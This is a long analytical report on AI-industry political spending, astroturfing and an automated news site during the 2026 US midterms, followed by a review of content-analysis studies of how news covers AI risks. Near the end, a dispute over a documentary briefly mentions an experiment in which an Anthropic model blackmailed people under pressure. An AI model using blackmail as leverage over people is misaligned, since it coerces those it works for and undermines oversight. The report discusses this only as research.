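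Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates in the 2026 midterms and found that the AI networks' advertisements often didn't mention AI. American Mission called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Think Big told voters in Utah that they could trust the Democrat Ben McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA". Leading the Future had funded both groups. An earlier advertisement for Gober came a little closer to the subject, with a line about promoting American technology investment in the race to beat China (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

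The network's first advertisement against Alex Bores did discuss AI. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who was running for Congress, had sponsored the RAISE Act. The version that passed the legislature required AI companies with revenue above $100 million to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. The advertisement said his approach would "crush innovation" and cost New York jobs. Those predictions are open to reasonable debate, but Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* found that the advertisement was wrong to say that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency entrepreneur, were backing Bores. Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, a movement whose organisations Bankman-Fried had supported before his arrest.

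An advertisement that never mentions AI can't change what viewers think about AI's risks. Its sponsors more likely want to win a legislator's gratitude or to deter other legislators from regulating the industry. Bores warned that the spending would deter lawmakers in other states. Both motives are inferences, though reasonable ones, and in either case a campaign could affect policy without first influencing news sources, media coverage or public belief.

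### Influencers and anonymous accounts

In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in *WIRED* that marketing agencies were offering social media influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's technological rise as a threat. The agency SM4 was running the campaign for Build American AI, and one of SM4's staff said the aim was to shift public debate subtly. The offers are well documented, since Lorenz received one herself, but it is less clear how many influencers accepted or whether they told viewers they were paid.

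Competition with China is a legitimate argument against some AI laws, and many people make it without being paid. But a viewer who hears it from several paid influencers may think they each reached that view independently.

Lorenz later worked with Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies. They linked Build American AI to two X accounts. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, while "John Doomer" posed as one of them, used violent language and posted a picture of an assault rifle. If Build American AI was behind both, it was helping to invent the kind of opponent it wanted the public to see. This charge is much more serious than paying for TikTok videos, and for now it should be treated as an allegation.

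### A grassroots list

Build American AI has advertised its list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. According to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*, which used data from Google and Meta, the group's recruiting advertisements had been seen 10 to 12 million times by early March 2026 and had cost $500,000 to $600,000, or a little over a dollar per supporter. The advertisements asked people for their contact details to help America "beat China" and keep jobs at home. The leaders of Leading the Future later said the list had close to a million supporters. Neither organisation answered Transformer's questions about the campaign.

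The spending is documented. It is fair to call the result astroturfing (making a paid campaign look like spontaneous support from citizens), with the qualification that the people on the list seem mostly to be real and many campaign groups advertise for members. The dispute is about what signing up meant. Some of the advertisements said "Congress must act now" or asked for a national standard, which a person who wanted strict regulation could support. But in its template letter to legislators, the group asks them to remove unnecessary regulations.

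A list like this can be useful even if few people on it would ever attend a meeting. Transformer describes how Stand With Crypto, a non-profit created by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, used its supporters to present the industry's demands as those of ordinary voters. Journalists who doubted that many crypto voters existed then had to mention the group's figures to the contrary.

### The data-centre campaign

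By the summer of 2026 many communities were fighting the construction of data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI systems run on. In August Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* reported that Build American AI would spend millions of dollars on the issue, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The money would pay for advertising, research, press work and what the group called grassroots engagement. The group also launched another super PAC, Building the Future, to back candidates who agreed with it.

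The message was fairly conciliatory. Build American AI said that data centres "must benefit communities first" and praised the governor of Texas for making companies pay for the electricity they use, although he had paused new grid approvals. The announcement made an ordinary cost-benefit argument and did not deny that data centres have drawbacks. It is good evidence of the plan, but not of how the money was later spent.

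### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026 a reporter calling himself Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Chen wanted comments for an article about an AI bill in Tennessee. He already had the article's title, and offered only written questions. Calvin passed the email to Johnston, who found no trace of Chen at his supposed employer, a news site called The Wire by Acutus.

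Johnston, in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, showed that AI had written most of the articles on a news site. The site had published 94 articles since late December without bylines or named editors, and described them as independent, "expert-sourced journalism". Johnston ran all 94 through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text. It classed 69 per cent as fully AI-generated, 28 per cent as partly AI-generated, and the remaining three articles as human-written. Detectors make mistakes, and the 28 per cent could include articles whose writers used AI only to edit.

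The site's own code is stronger evidence. The site sent visitors' browsers parts of its editorial interface, including a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a box for questions that the "AI interviewer" should ask. The interface shows only what the site could do, but a publicly accessible database also recorded how each article had been made. An automated reviewer checked the drafts for style, sourcing and accuracy. A typical review took 44 seconds from the first correction to the last, and someone typically published the article 10 seconds later. Of the 94 articles, 42 were published while the reviewer still had them marked as needing revision. Together with the detector results, these records leave little doubt that the work was automated. The same code strongly suggests, but does not prove, that Chen himself was a piece of software.

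Some of the people quoted were real. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with a group of independent journalists. In another article, Acutus listed the clients of John Sherman, an AI safety campaigner who also runs a video production firm, and reported asking them whether they would keep working with him. Sending questions like that can do some harm even if a site has hardly any readers.

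The evidence of who paid is weaker, and it consists of several links:

1. Patrick Hynes, the president of a public relations firm called Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of the four posts on X that linked to Acutus. The site quoted him as a source and often favoured his clients.
2. Novus lists Targeted Victory as a client.
3. Moffatt, who co-founded Targeted Victory, also leads Leading the Future.
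4. About 15 per cent of the articles concerned AI, and they made arguments similar to Leading the Future's.

The second and third links are documented. The first makes it likely, but does not prove, that Hynes's firm was involved in the site. None of them proves that Leading the Future ordered or paid for an article. Futurism reported the links but said they were "not a smoking gun". Only a small share of the articles, around 14, were about AI, which also suggests that the site was more a service a public relations firm ran for many clients, including the drug and cryptocurrency industries, than a project of the AI industry. Johnston has a personal stake, since he says an anonymous account connected to the same political operation had targeted him.

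Leading the Future then said that it had known nothing about Acutus, that an outside vendor appeared to have used the platform, and that it had ended the vendor's engagement. This supports Johnston's suspicion of a connection, but leaves open whether the super PAC was knowingly behind the site, as he suggested. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* reports that the site has published nothing new since the exposure and had attracted almost no traffic before it, so it can have changed very few readers' minds directly. The site did invite AI companies' web crawlers to read its articles, so its operators may have hoped to reach people through chatbots, but nobody has shown that this worked.

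### Subpoenas and a children's coalition

Critics also regard some of OpenAI's legal tactics as part of a campaign. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, the company subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that a sheriff's deputy served him a subpoena at home during dinner. It demanded his communications about SB 53, a California AI bill that Encode was then supporting and that was narrower than its predecessor, SB 1047. The NBC News article by a Tarbell fellow that OpenAI complained about covered these subpoenas.

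Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had entered the litigation by filing a brief on Musk's side, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it. That is a fair question for a group that joins a lawsuit. Calvin answered that Musk was not a funder. But OpenAI's interest in Encode's funding does much less to explain why it requested messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, said publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great". The charge that OpenAI meant to frighten its critics is an inference from what the documented subpoenas requested and who received them.

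Johnston also mentions accusations in April 2026 that OpenAI had quietly organised a children's safety coalition to lend credibility to its own policies. If member groups did not know of the company's role, the coalition would resemble the front groups that tobacco companies created. OpenAI's spokesman told *The New York Times* the following month that the company had proposed some of the strongest child-safety rules in the country. The accusation remains unproven, but his statement does not settle it, because a company can want such rules and still hide its part in promoting them.

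### Public First and Anthropic's money

In late 2025 two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who want to regulate AI. Its structure closely resembles its rival's. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), funds a bipartisan super PAC called Public First PAC, as well as Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. Like "American Mission", none of these names mentions AI.

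Koltai found that their advertisements also left out AI and portrayed Donald Trump differently for different audiences. In Texas, Defending Our Values supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz while Jobs and Democracy supported the Democrat Colin Allred. Both sides have campaigned this way in elections over AI policy, whether or not it is deceptive.

Public First Action has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The sources of most of the other $40 million are not public. Leading the Future must name its donors because it is a super PAC, but Build American AI is as closed about its donors as Public First Action. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the Public First network.

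Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic stipulated that its donation to Public First Action could not be spent on elections. The condition may limit the group's total election spending less than it seems to. Filings show that Public First Action had passed $24.3 million to its three super PACs by the end of October. It could have taken all of that from its other donors and used Anthropic's money for everything else, such as issue advertising and staff. Anthropic could then truthfully say that it had not paid for any election advertisements, even though its donation had freed other money for them. Outsiders can't check how the organisation kept the funds apart, because it does not have to publish its accounts in that detail.

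Transformer also objects to Public First Action describing its work as a fight against "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, a technology company valued at $380 billion. The description is misleading in the same way as a "grassroots" list built with paid advertising, though Public First's supporters could reply that Anthropic is funding a campaign for regulation that would apply to Anthropic itself.

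People who worry about AI pay content creators too. The Future of Life Institute, which also helps to fund Tarbell, runs a programme that supports creators who raise awareness of AI risks. The institute publicises this programme, an important difference from an agency that privately approaches influencers for a client. Viewers may still not know that a video's creator received a grant unless the creator mentions it. The same standard of disclosure ought to apply to a $5,000 video about China and a sponsored video about extinction.

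### What the two networks spent

Estimates of the spending differ because they count different things. After the election, NDTV Profit published totals for both networks, using Public First's own figure for its spending. UA.News' *Independent groups spent $3.1 billion on US congressional elections* reports an outside tally of spending on candidates up to late October.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
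|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125 million (Koltai) | $80 million (Scripps News) |
| Spent on the midterms (NDTV Profit) | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spent by each side of the regulation debate, to late October (UA.News) | About $36 million | About $25.6 million |
| Spent on the Bores primary (NDTV Profit) | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Whether Public First or its rival, Leading the Future, spent more depends on which spending is counted. Public First spent more by its own count, but much less according to the outside tally. The gap of about $37 million between Public First's two figures is probably mostly issue advertising and other work that a 501(c)(4) does not have to report as election spending. Leading the Future's totals also differ, partly because it spent more than $2 million on the Florida governor's race, which a count of federal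 races would not include.

Using FEC records, Sledge counted $50.7 million in spending by both networks in the primaries, of which $21.3 million, or 42 per cent, went on the Bores race. Some of Bores's support came from people with a direct financial interest in Anthropic. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor, had pledged another $3.5 million. Bores lost and blamed AI "oligarchs", though groups partly funded by AI money had spent nearly twice as much for him as against him.

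After that race the networks became more cautious. By Sledge's count, only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election, and Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in safe seats. Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Supporting candidates who would probably win anyway does little to change the result, but it may help a donor gain access to them later.

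The sums that campaign groups announce are a poor guide to what they spend, so adding them up will exaggerate the scale of the campaigns. In March 2026 a group called Innovation Council Action said it had $100 million to promote President Trump's AI agenda. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record of any spending by the group. The group's spokesman insisted that the reports of its spending and structure were accurate.

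### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI say the companies' warnings about AI are themselves a campaign. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate committee that the government license the most capable models. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, responded that people who were sincerely worried about AI were helping companies that wanted protection from competition. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, also accused large technology companies of exaggerating the danger to hold back smaller rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on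 fear-mongering".

These critics charge that AI companies' warnings work as advertising for a powerful product, and that the companies seek regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. A company could be guilty of one without the other. A firm that only wanted publicity would warn loudly and then lobby against binding rules, while a firm seeking capture would want the rules to pass.

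Amodei replied to Sacks that SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its strictest requirements, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. The RAISE Act had a similar exemption. These points are a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to harm small firms with paperwork. They are weaker evidence that the laws burden Anthropic, because SB 53 mostly required large developers to publish the kind of safety plans that Anthropic already published. Anthropic could even benefit if the law made its larger rivals do the same.

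Some people who warn about AI have no company to promote. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that people building AI sincerely feared it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." His resignation is good evidence of his own sincerity, but not of executives' motives. The capture theory also doesn't easily explain why many academics in the AI Impacts surveys saw a real chance of extinction, though they had no model to sell.

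The critics also have interests. Andreessen's firm is among Leading the Future's main donors, and Sacks welcomed the Innovation Council's promised $100 million. The charge of regulatory capture could also apply to Leading the Future. Its donors want a national framework to replace state laws, and its affiliates have not explained what the national standard would require. A weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws would be worth a great deal to the companies it regulated.

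More evidence could help to separate the explanations:

- **Private lobbying.** If the warnings are advertising, a company should oppose binding rules when the public isn't watching. In 2023 *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act while Altman was calling for regulation around the world. That fits the advertising charge better than the capture one, though a company may honestly want some rules and dislike others.
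- **Costs.** Sincere companies should sometimes support laws that would hurt them more than their competitors, or give up revenue because of a danger they have described. Support for laws that match their existing practice tells us little.
- **Timing.** Warnings written mainly as advertising should cluster around product launches and fundraising. If they follow test results and accidents instead, the charge becomes less convincing.
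- **Internal documents.** Staff who privately thought the danger remote while the company described it as urgent would give the critics a strong case. This would be the reverse of what the tobacco files revealed.

Even proof of a selfish motive would leave open whether the warning was correct, which depends on the evidence about AI systems.

### Comparison with tobacco and oil

Most of the AI campaigns' methods have a counterpart in the older industries, although the evidence for some of them is weak.

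| Tobacco and oil | AI since 2023 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the subject to freedom or jobs | Leading the Future and Build American AI talk about jobs, China and conflicting state rules | Documented |
| Finding voices that seem independent | Offers to influencers on behalf of Build American AI; grants to creators who warn about AI | Documented, though the grants are publicised |
| Hiding the sponsor behind a front group | Undisclosed donors to Build American AI and Public First Action | Documented |
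| | OpenAI's role in a children's safety coalition | Alleged |
| Supplying the press with favourable material | Acutus offered its articles free to other publishers | Automation documented, sponsor inferred |
| Asking for more certainty before acting | Some opponents of SB 1047 called catastrophic risks hypothetical | Documented, but not a main theme of Leading the Future |
| Recruiting scientists to dispute the danger | No known programme | None |

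Build American AI only partly fits the definition of a front group. Its connection to Leading the Future is public, and its name mentions AI, whereas the name of RJ Reynolds' group, Get Government Off Our Back, did not mention tobacco. But voters cannot find out who pays for Build American AI's advertisements. Nor can they find out who pays for Public First Action's, apart from Anthropic.

The most important tactic missing from the AI industry's campaign is a sustained attack on the science. Nobody has found an AI equivalent of the oil industry's plan to recruit scientists or the tobacco industry's research programme. Leading the Future's heads did promise to "expose and challenge the misinformation" of ideological groups, and individuals such as LeCun dispute the gravest risks, apparently from conviction. But the advertisements rarely include claims that AI is safe or that experts disagree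 about it.

One reason may be that AI researchers already disagree about the gravest risks, so opponents of regulation have less need to manufacture doubt than tobacco and oil companies had. Several AI companies' own leaders have also warned of catastrophe, which would make outright denial awkward for a network whose largest individual donors include OpenAI's president. It is easier to argue that a state law would eliminate jobs or help China, and voters can accept that argument without changing their minds about how dangerous AI is.

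## What counts of news coverage show

Researchers mainly use content analysis to check whether a campaign has changed what journalists publish. They have used it to measure false balance in climate and vaccine news, but in AI news they have mostly counted topics, sources and tone.

### How a content analysis works

Researchers begin with a sample, often every article in a set of newspapers that contains a search term, or a random selection of those articles. They define categories, such as "gives both sides roughly equal attention", and coders assign each article to one. Two people usually code some of the same articles independently to check that they understand the categories the same way. A common measure of their agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected from guessing. If two coders disagree on 10 articles in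 100 and would have disagreed on 50 by guessing, alpha is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8. Most researchers consider that good, but coders can agree almost perfectly even when a category is badly chosen.

Recent studies of AI news use language models to classify articles, because tens of thousands of articles are too many for a research team to read. Researchers test the model on a smaller set that people have already classified. Recall is the share of relevant items that the model finds, and precision is the share of the items it flags that are relevant. The F1 score combines the two on a scale from 0 to 1.

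### Climate change

The best-known count of false balance is *Balance as Bias* (2004) by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff. They randomly sampled 636 articles about global warming published between 1988 and 2002 in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Just over half of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural variation explains it. Another 35 per cent included both views but emphasised the human contribution. The remaining articles, about 12 per cent, gave only one view, split almost evenly between the two.

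The science became much firmer during those 15 years. In judging Exxon, Supran and Oreskes treated doubts about the human contribution as reasonable until 1995. By that standard, a balanced article was defensible in 1990 but not in 2002. The problem also faded fairly quickly. Maxwell Boykoff repeated the analysis for the following years and found that by 2005 American newspapers no longer differed significantly from the scientific consensus.

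Lucy McAllister and colleagues (2021) extended the work to 17 newspapers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They coded 4,856 articles from 2005 to 2019 and judged about 90 per cent accurate on the human contribution to warming. Conservative papers such as Canada's *National Post* and Britain's *Daily Mail* were less accurate. The coders judged only what an article conveyed about the cause of warming, so it could count as accurate and still exaggerate the cost of cutting emissions.

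Alexander Petersen and colleagues (2019) compared the media visibility of 386 prominent contrarians with that of 386 highly cited climate scientists, using about 100,000 print and online items. The contrarians appeared in 49 per cent more items than the scientists. In 30 mainstream outlets the gap was only 1 per cent, so most of the contrarians' advantage came from blogs and smaller or more partisan sites. Some of the difference also came from how the groups were chosen, since the contrarian list drew on people known for their public campaigning, while the scientists qualified through their research. The mainstream outlets still overrepresented contrarians, giving the average contrarian on the list about as much attention as the average leading scientist even though few climate specialists are contrarians.

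Sociologist Rachel Wetts (2020) studied an earlier step, how sources get into the news. She used plagiarism-detection software to look for text from 1,768 press releases about climate change in three national American newspapers between 1985 and 2014. The newspapers picked up about 14 per cent of the releases that opposed climate action and 7 per cent of those that supported it. Large companies and business coalitions also got more coverage than other organisations, while providers of scientific and technical services got less. The software can't detect when a release prompted a reporter to make a phone call, so it probably misses some influence on both sides.

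Releases opposing action were twice as likely to be covered, but they made up only about a tenth of the total, so they still received less coverage than the rest. In a batch of 1,000, newspapers would use 14 of the 100 opposing releases and 63 of the other 900. Opponents' share would rise from 10 per cent of the releases sent out to 18 per cent of those used, which is a substantial distortion but still far from equal coverage.

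Readers may also learn little about consensus from accurate articles. Eric Merkley (2020) analysed about 280,000 American news stories on ten issues where experts largely agree, including climate change, and found that few mentioned the agreement. An accurate report on a melting glacier, for example, can leave the reader with no idea whether 60 or 97 per cent of specialists think humans are causing climate change.

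### The MMR vaccine

Christopher Clarke (2008) examined how leading British and American newspapers covered the supposed link between vaccines and autism. Many articles presented both the claim and its rebuttal and left readers to choose between them, although the evidence clearly favoured the rebuttal.

Tammy Speers and Justin Lewis (2004) looked more closely at British coverage in 2002, the peak of the MMR scare, and found that journalists questioned the vaccine's defenders hard and its critics much less. When journalists tried to be balanced, they mostly told audiences that two rival bodies of evidence existed. According to the doctor and writer Ben Goldacre, fewer than a third of that year's broadsheet reports mentioned the overwhelming evidence that the vaccine was safe. Tony Blair, then prime minister, would not say whether his baby son had been vaccinated, and more stories mentioned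 the son than mentioned Andrew Wakefield.

An article about the Blairs might contain no medical claim and still give parents the impression that the vaccine was controversial. A study that coded only expert statements would miss this.

### Who speaks in AI news

The usual baseline for AI coverage is *An Industry-Led Debate*, a Reuters Institute study led by J. Scott Brennen. It covered eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets in 2018, before chatbots made AI widely known. Nielsen later wrote in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that nearly 60 per cent of the articles were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry also supplied 33 per cent of the distinct sources. Academics made up about 17 per cent, according to the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*.

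These figures may understate the industry's presence. If a study counts each source once, a chief executive quoted in 50 articles counts the same as a lecturer quoted in one. Some academics also work for technology companies. When the Reuters Institute studied how often the news mentioned prominent AI scholars, it recorded their industry affiliations. It chose the scholars by their standing on Google Scholar, so they do not represent the whole field.

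Other early research had similar findings. Nielsen cites a Canadian team that found AI covered mainly as business news, with very few critical voices in the established media. He also cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was positive and focused on economics. Nearly all of this work predates the boom in generative AI.

Coverage since then seems to have become more guarded. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading American dailies, found a generally cautious tone and more attention to everyday uses and present effects than to speculative futures. The tone was more positive only in articles where developers or vendors alone discussed their own tools. The sources may have influenced the tone, but newspapers are also more likely to quote only the manufacturer in short items about product launches, which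 would probably be upbeat whoever was quoted.

The British and American results are compatible, because news coverage can rely on company sources without being enthusiastic about the technology. This distinction matters more for AI than it did for tobacco. Tobacco executives appeared in the news to reassure people, whereas Sam Altman has told a Senate committee that AI could do great harm. A coder who records only "industry" would put him in the same category as someone promoting office software, so a count of industry sources cannot show whether the industry is making the technology look safe or dangerous.

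João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes their main finding as a recurring discourse of "open-ended technological inevitability", in which journalists treated the arrival of AI as unavoidable and its consequences as uncertain. All three newspapers compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães rejects the charge that journalists simply hyped AI, but thinks they served the largest technology companies by giving too little space to people who want to resist it.

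If he is right, frightening coverage could suit the industry about as well as flattering coverage does, because a reader who believes that nobody can stop AI has little reason to support a law meant to stop it. However, a study that identifies a common way of talking about AI does not show that most articles use it.

### Caution and ordinary bad news

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, examined whether cautious coverage conveys anything particular about AI. They collected articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used two language models to record the moral, keywords and overall tone of each of 8,924 articles about AI. North American stories were more likely to have morals about risk, greed, exploitation and bias, and less likely to have morals about progress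 and cooperation.

However, North American news was more negative in general. The team compared the AI articles with 4,000 others and estimated how likely articles in each group were to have a negative tone.

| | Articles about AI | Other articles |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% negative | 40.8% negative |
| The other three regions | 12.8–14.7% negative | 14.9–24.5% negative |

North American journalists were thus less negative about AI than about other subjects. This is fairly good evidence that they did not single out AI for harsh treatment, although the comparison articles were not a random sample of the news. They came from the same search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" but were judged not to have AI as a central topic. Some mentioned AI in passing, and others, such as those about Air India, matched by accident.

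Piper and Pearman also adjusted for tone directly. North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to carry a cautionary moral, and the gap fell to 5 points among articles of similar tone. This adjustment is harder to interpret because a warning can itself make an article negative, so adjusting for tone may remove part of the difference the researchers want to measure. The two models' results for which moral keywords mattered most also matched only weakly to moderately, so the broad contrast between regions is more reliable than the exact figures.

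### Which dangers the news covers

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the largest count of AI risks in the news that separates out extinction. It covers 42,853 English-language articles on AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model found negative effects of AI in 16,312 of them. The study's existential risk category included human extinction, loss of control over AI systems, and AI whose aims conflict with human interests.

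The table shows each category's share of the articles that reported harm and its implied share of all retrieved AI articles. An article could fall into several categories.

| Category | Share of articles reporting harm | Implied share of all AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% | 19.3% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% | 12.5% |
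| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and effects on mental health | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Existential | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental | 1.9% | 0.7% |

The figures for existential risk are approximate. Two of the researchers coded 1,060 harms by hand and agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.97, but the model did much worse on the same harms. Its F1 score across all the categories was 0.60, and it put about 15 per cent of the harms into plainly wrong categories. The team kept only the six categories in which the model had found at least 70 per cent of the relevant cases. In some of these, over a third of the harms the model flagged did not belong there. The sample also includes only about a quarter of the articles the researchers tried to download, mostly because of paywalls and dead links.

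Still, errors of this size are unlikely to turn a small category into a dominant one. Economic risks alone appeared in 25.3 per cent of the articles reporting harm, more than three times the share for existential risk. The existential share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 per cent, and lowest in Africa.

Right-wing outlets covered existential risk somewhat more than left-wing ones, at 9.1 per cent against 6.8. A six-country study by the same team, Allaham and colleagues, suggests that the two also meant different things by a failure of AI safety. In its American sample, left-wing outlets wrote about weaknesses in existing systems, such as ChatGPT's easily broken safeguards, while right-wing outlets concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control.

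Right-wing and left-wing outlets also covered different concerns under discrimination and toxic content, a category that appeared in 36.1 per cent of right-wing articles and 24.9 per cent of left-wing ones. Right-wing outlets complained about Google's Gemini drawing America's founders as people of colour and about chatbots that favoured the left. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that discriminated against non-white applicants and on a pregnant black woman arrested after a facial recognition error. The higher right-wing percentage therefore doesn't show that conservatives worried more about racial bias. These are examples the researchers selected, not separate counts, and the right-wing sample was small, at roughly 460 articles.

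Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, used a computer to find clusters of related words in 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter accounts. The newspapers wrote relatively more about the parts of AI systems, such as smart speakers, while Twitter users wrote relatively more about social issues, such as European law. Among the topics selected to illustrate the results, the one labelled "existential risk" came from Twitter and typically included words such as "take over", "destroy" and "wipe out". The nearest equivalent from the newspapers centred on campaigns, with words such as "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons". The newspapers may therefore have covered the danger largely as something campaigners were saying.

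### Does the press play down extinction or inflate it?

Critics make opposite complaints about how the press covers the risk of extinction from AI. In May 2023, after hundreds of researchers and executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, CNN complained in its media newsletter that news organisations had treated it as "just another headline". Some had not put the story on their home pages. CNN compared this with the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, when newsrooms reported on the virus without conveying how serious it was.

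Others think the press inflated the danger. Nirit Weiss-Blatt has argued that journalists divert attention from discrimination, inequality and environmental damage by emphasising possible extinction. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* suggests that AI executives saw the power of the extinction story and promoted it, and that journalists probably found it more relatable than statistical bias.

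The count by Allaham and colleagues mostly contradicts the complaint that extinction crowded out other harms. Among articles reporting harm, 13 per cent covered discrimination and bias and 13.6 per cent covered privacy, each nearly twice the share that covered existential risk. The exception is the environment, which received only about a quarter as much coverage as existential risk. This gives Weiss-Blatt's argument some support on that subject, but the figures cannot show that reporters would have written about water and electricity if they had not been writing about extinction.

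The same count also gives some support to the opposite view, since only 2.8 per cent of AI articles mentioned existential risk. Whether that is too little depends on the standard. It is close to the 3 per cent of researchers in the London survey who named existential risk as their main worry. But in the latest AI Impacts survey, half the respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and a person who takes those odds seriously could reasonably expect more articles to mention them. Content analysis cannot settle how much coverage a small or uncertain chance of vast harm deserves.

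The studies also measure each side's main complaint poorly. CNN complained about urgency and placement, while the researchers counted whether an article mentioned a risk. A front-page warning and a sentence near the end of a technology column would each count once, as would an article that mocked the idea of extinction, if it described extinction as a harm. AlgorithmWatch's complaint is about who benefits, and testing it requires knowing who said what and whether the reporter challenged it.

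Averages can also hide bursts of attention. The counts run from early 2022 to late 2024, and extinction may have dominated the news for a week in May 2023 and then almost vanished. They also stop well before September 2026, when Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic among people who had just discovered that leading researchers debate the odds of human extinction. If so many people really were surprised, earlier coverage had not reached them. That favours the first complaint, although people can overlook a subject that newspapers have covered many times.

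The broad version of each complaint looks wrong for 2022 to 2024, when extinction appeared in AI news but was not its main subject. The narrower complaints, about prominence and lack of scrutiny, remain largely untested. In the dissertation *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, Horvathova set out to identify who promotes the extinction narrative in British news and whose views are missing. She used critical discourse analysis, a method of interpreting how texts present their subjects and whose interests this serves. No study found so far, from 2026 or earlier, counts who is quoted on catastrophic risk across a large sample of news.

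### The dispute over *The AI Doc*

The clearest accusation of false balance in the AI debate concerns *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a film directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell that opened in cinemas in March 2026. Roher, who is about to become a father, interviews prominent people in AI to find out whether he should be frightened. His interviewees include safety campaigners, critics of present-day harms, enthusiasts, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

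Weiss-Blatt objected in Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* that the film presents Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to exterminate humanity, and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li as though they had equal authority. In her view, the film opens with the most frightening predictions, hardly challenges them, and does not tell viewers about its speakers' more extreme positions. Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and Connor Leahy, another interviewee, has called for a 20-year halt to AI development.

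Weiss-Blatt also accused the film of getting facts wrong. For example, an interviewee says that Anthropic's model learned to blackmail people "on its own". According to her, the researchers had put the model under strong pressure and tried hundreds of prompts before it behaved that way. If her account of the experiment is right, this is a good criticism of the film's accuracy, but it doesn't show that the film gave any camp too much or too little time.

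The charge of false balance is weaker, because AI researchers are almost evenly divided on whether the chance of extinction or comparable disempowerment is at least 10 per cent. Altman and Demis Hassabis, who both appear in the film, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so insiders were concerned about it too. Weiss-Blatt introduces Yudkowsky as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction, but a reviewer she quotes points out that he also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

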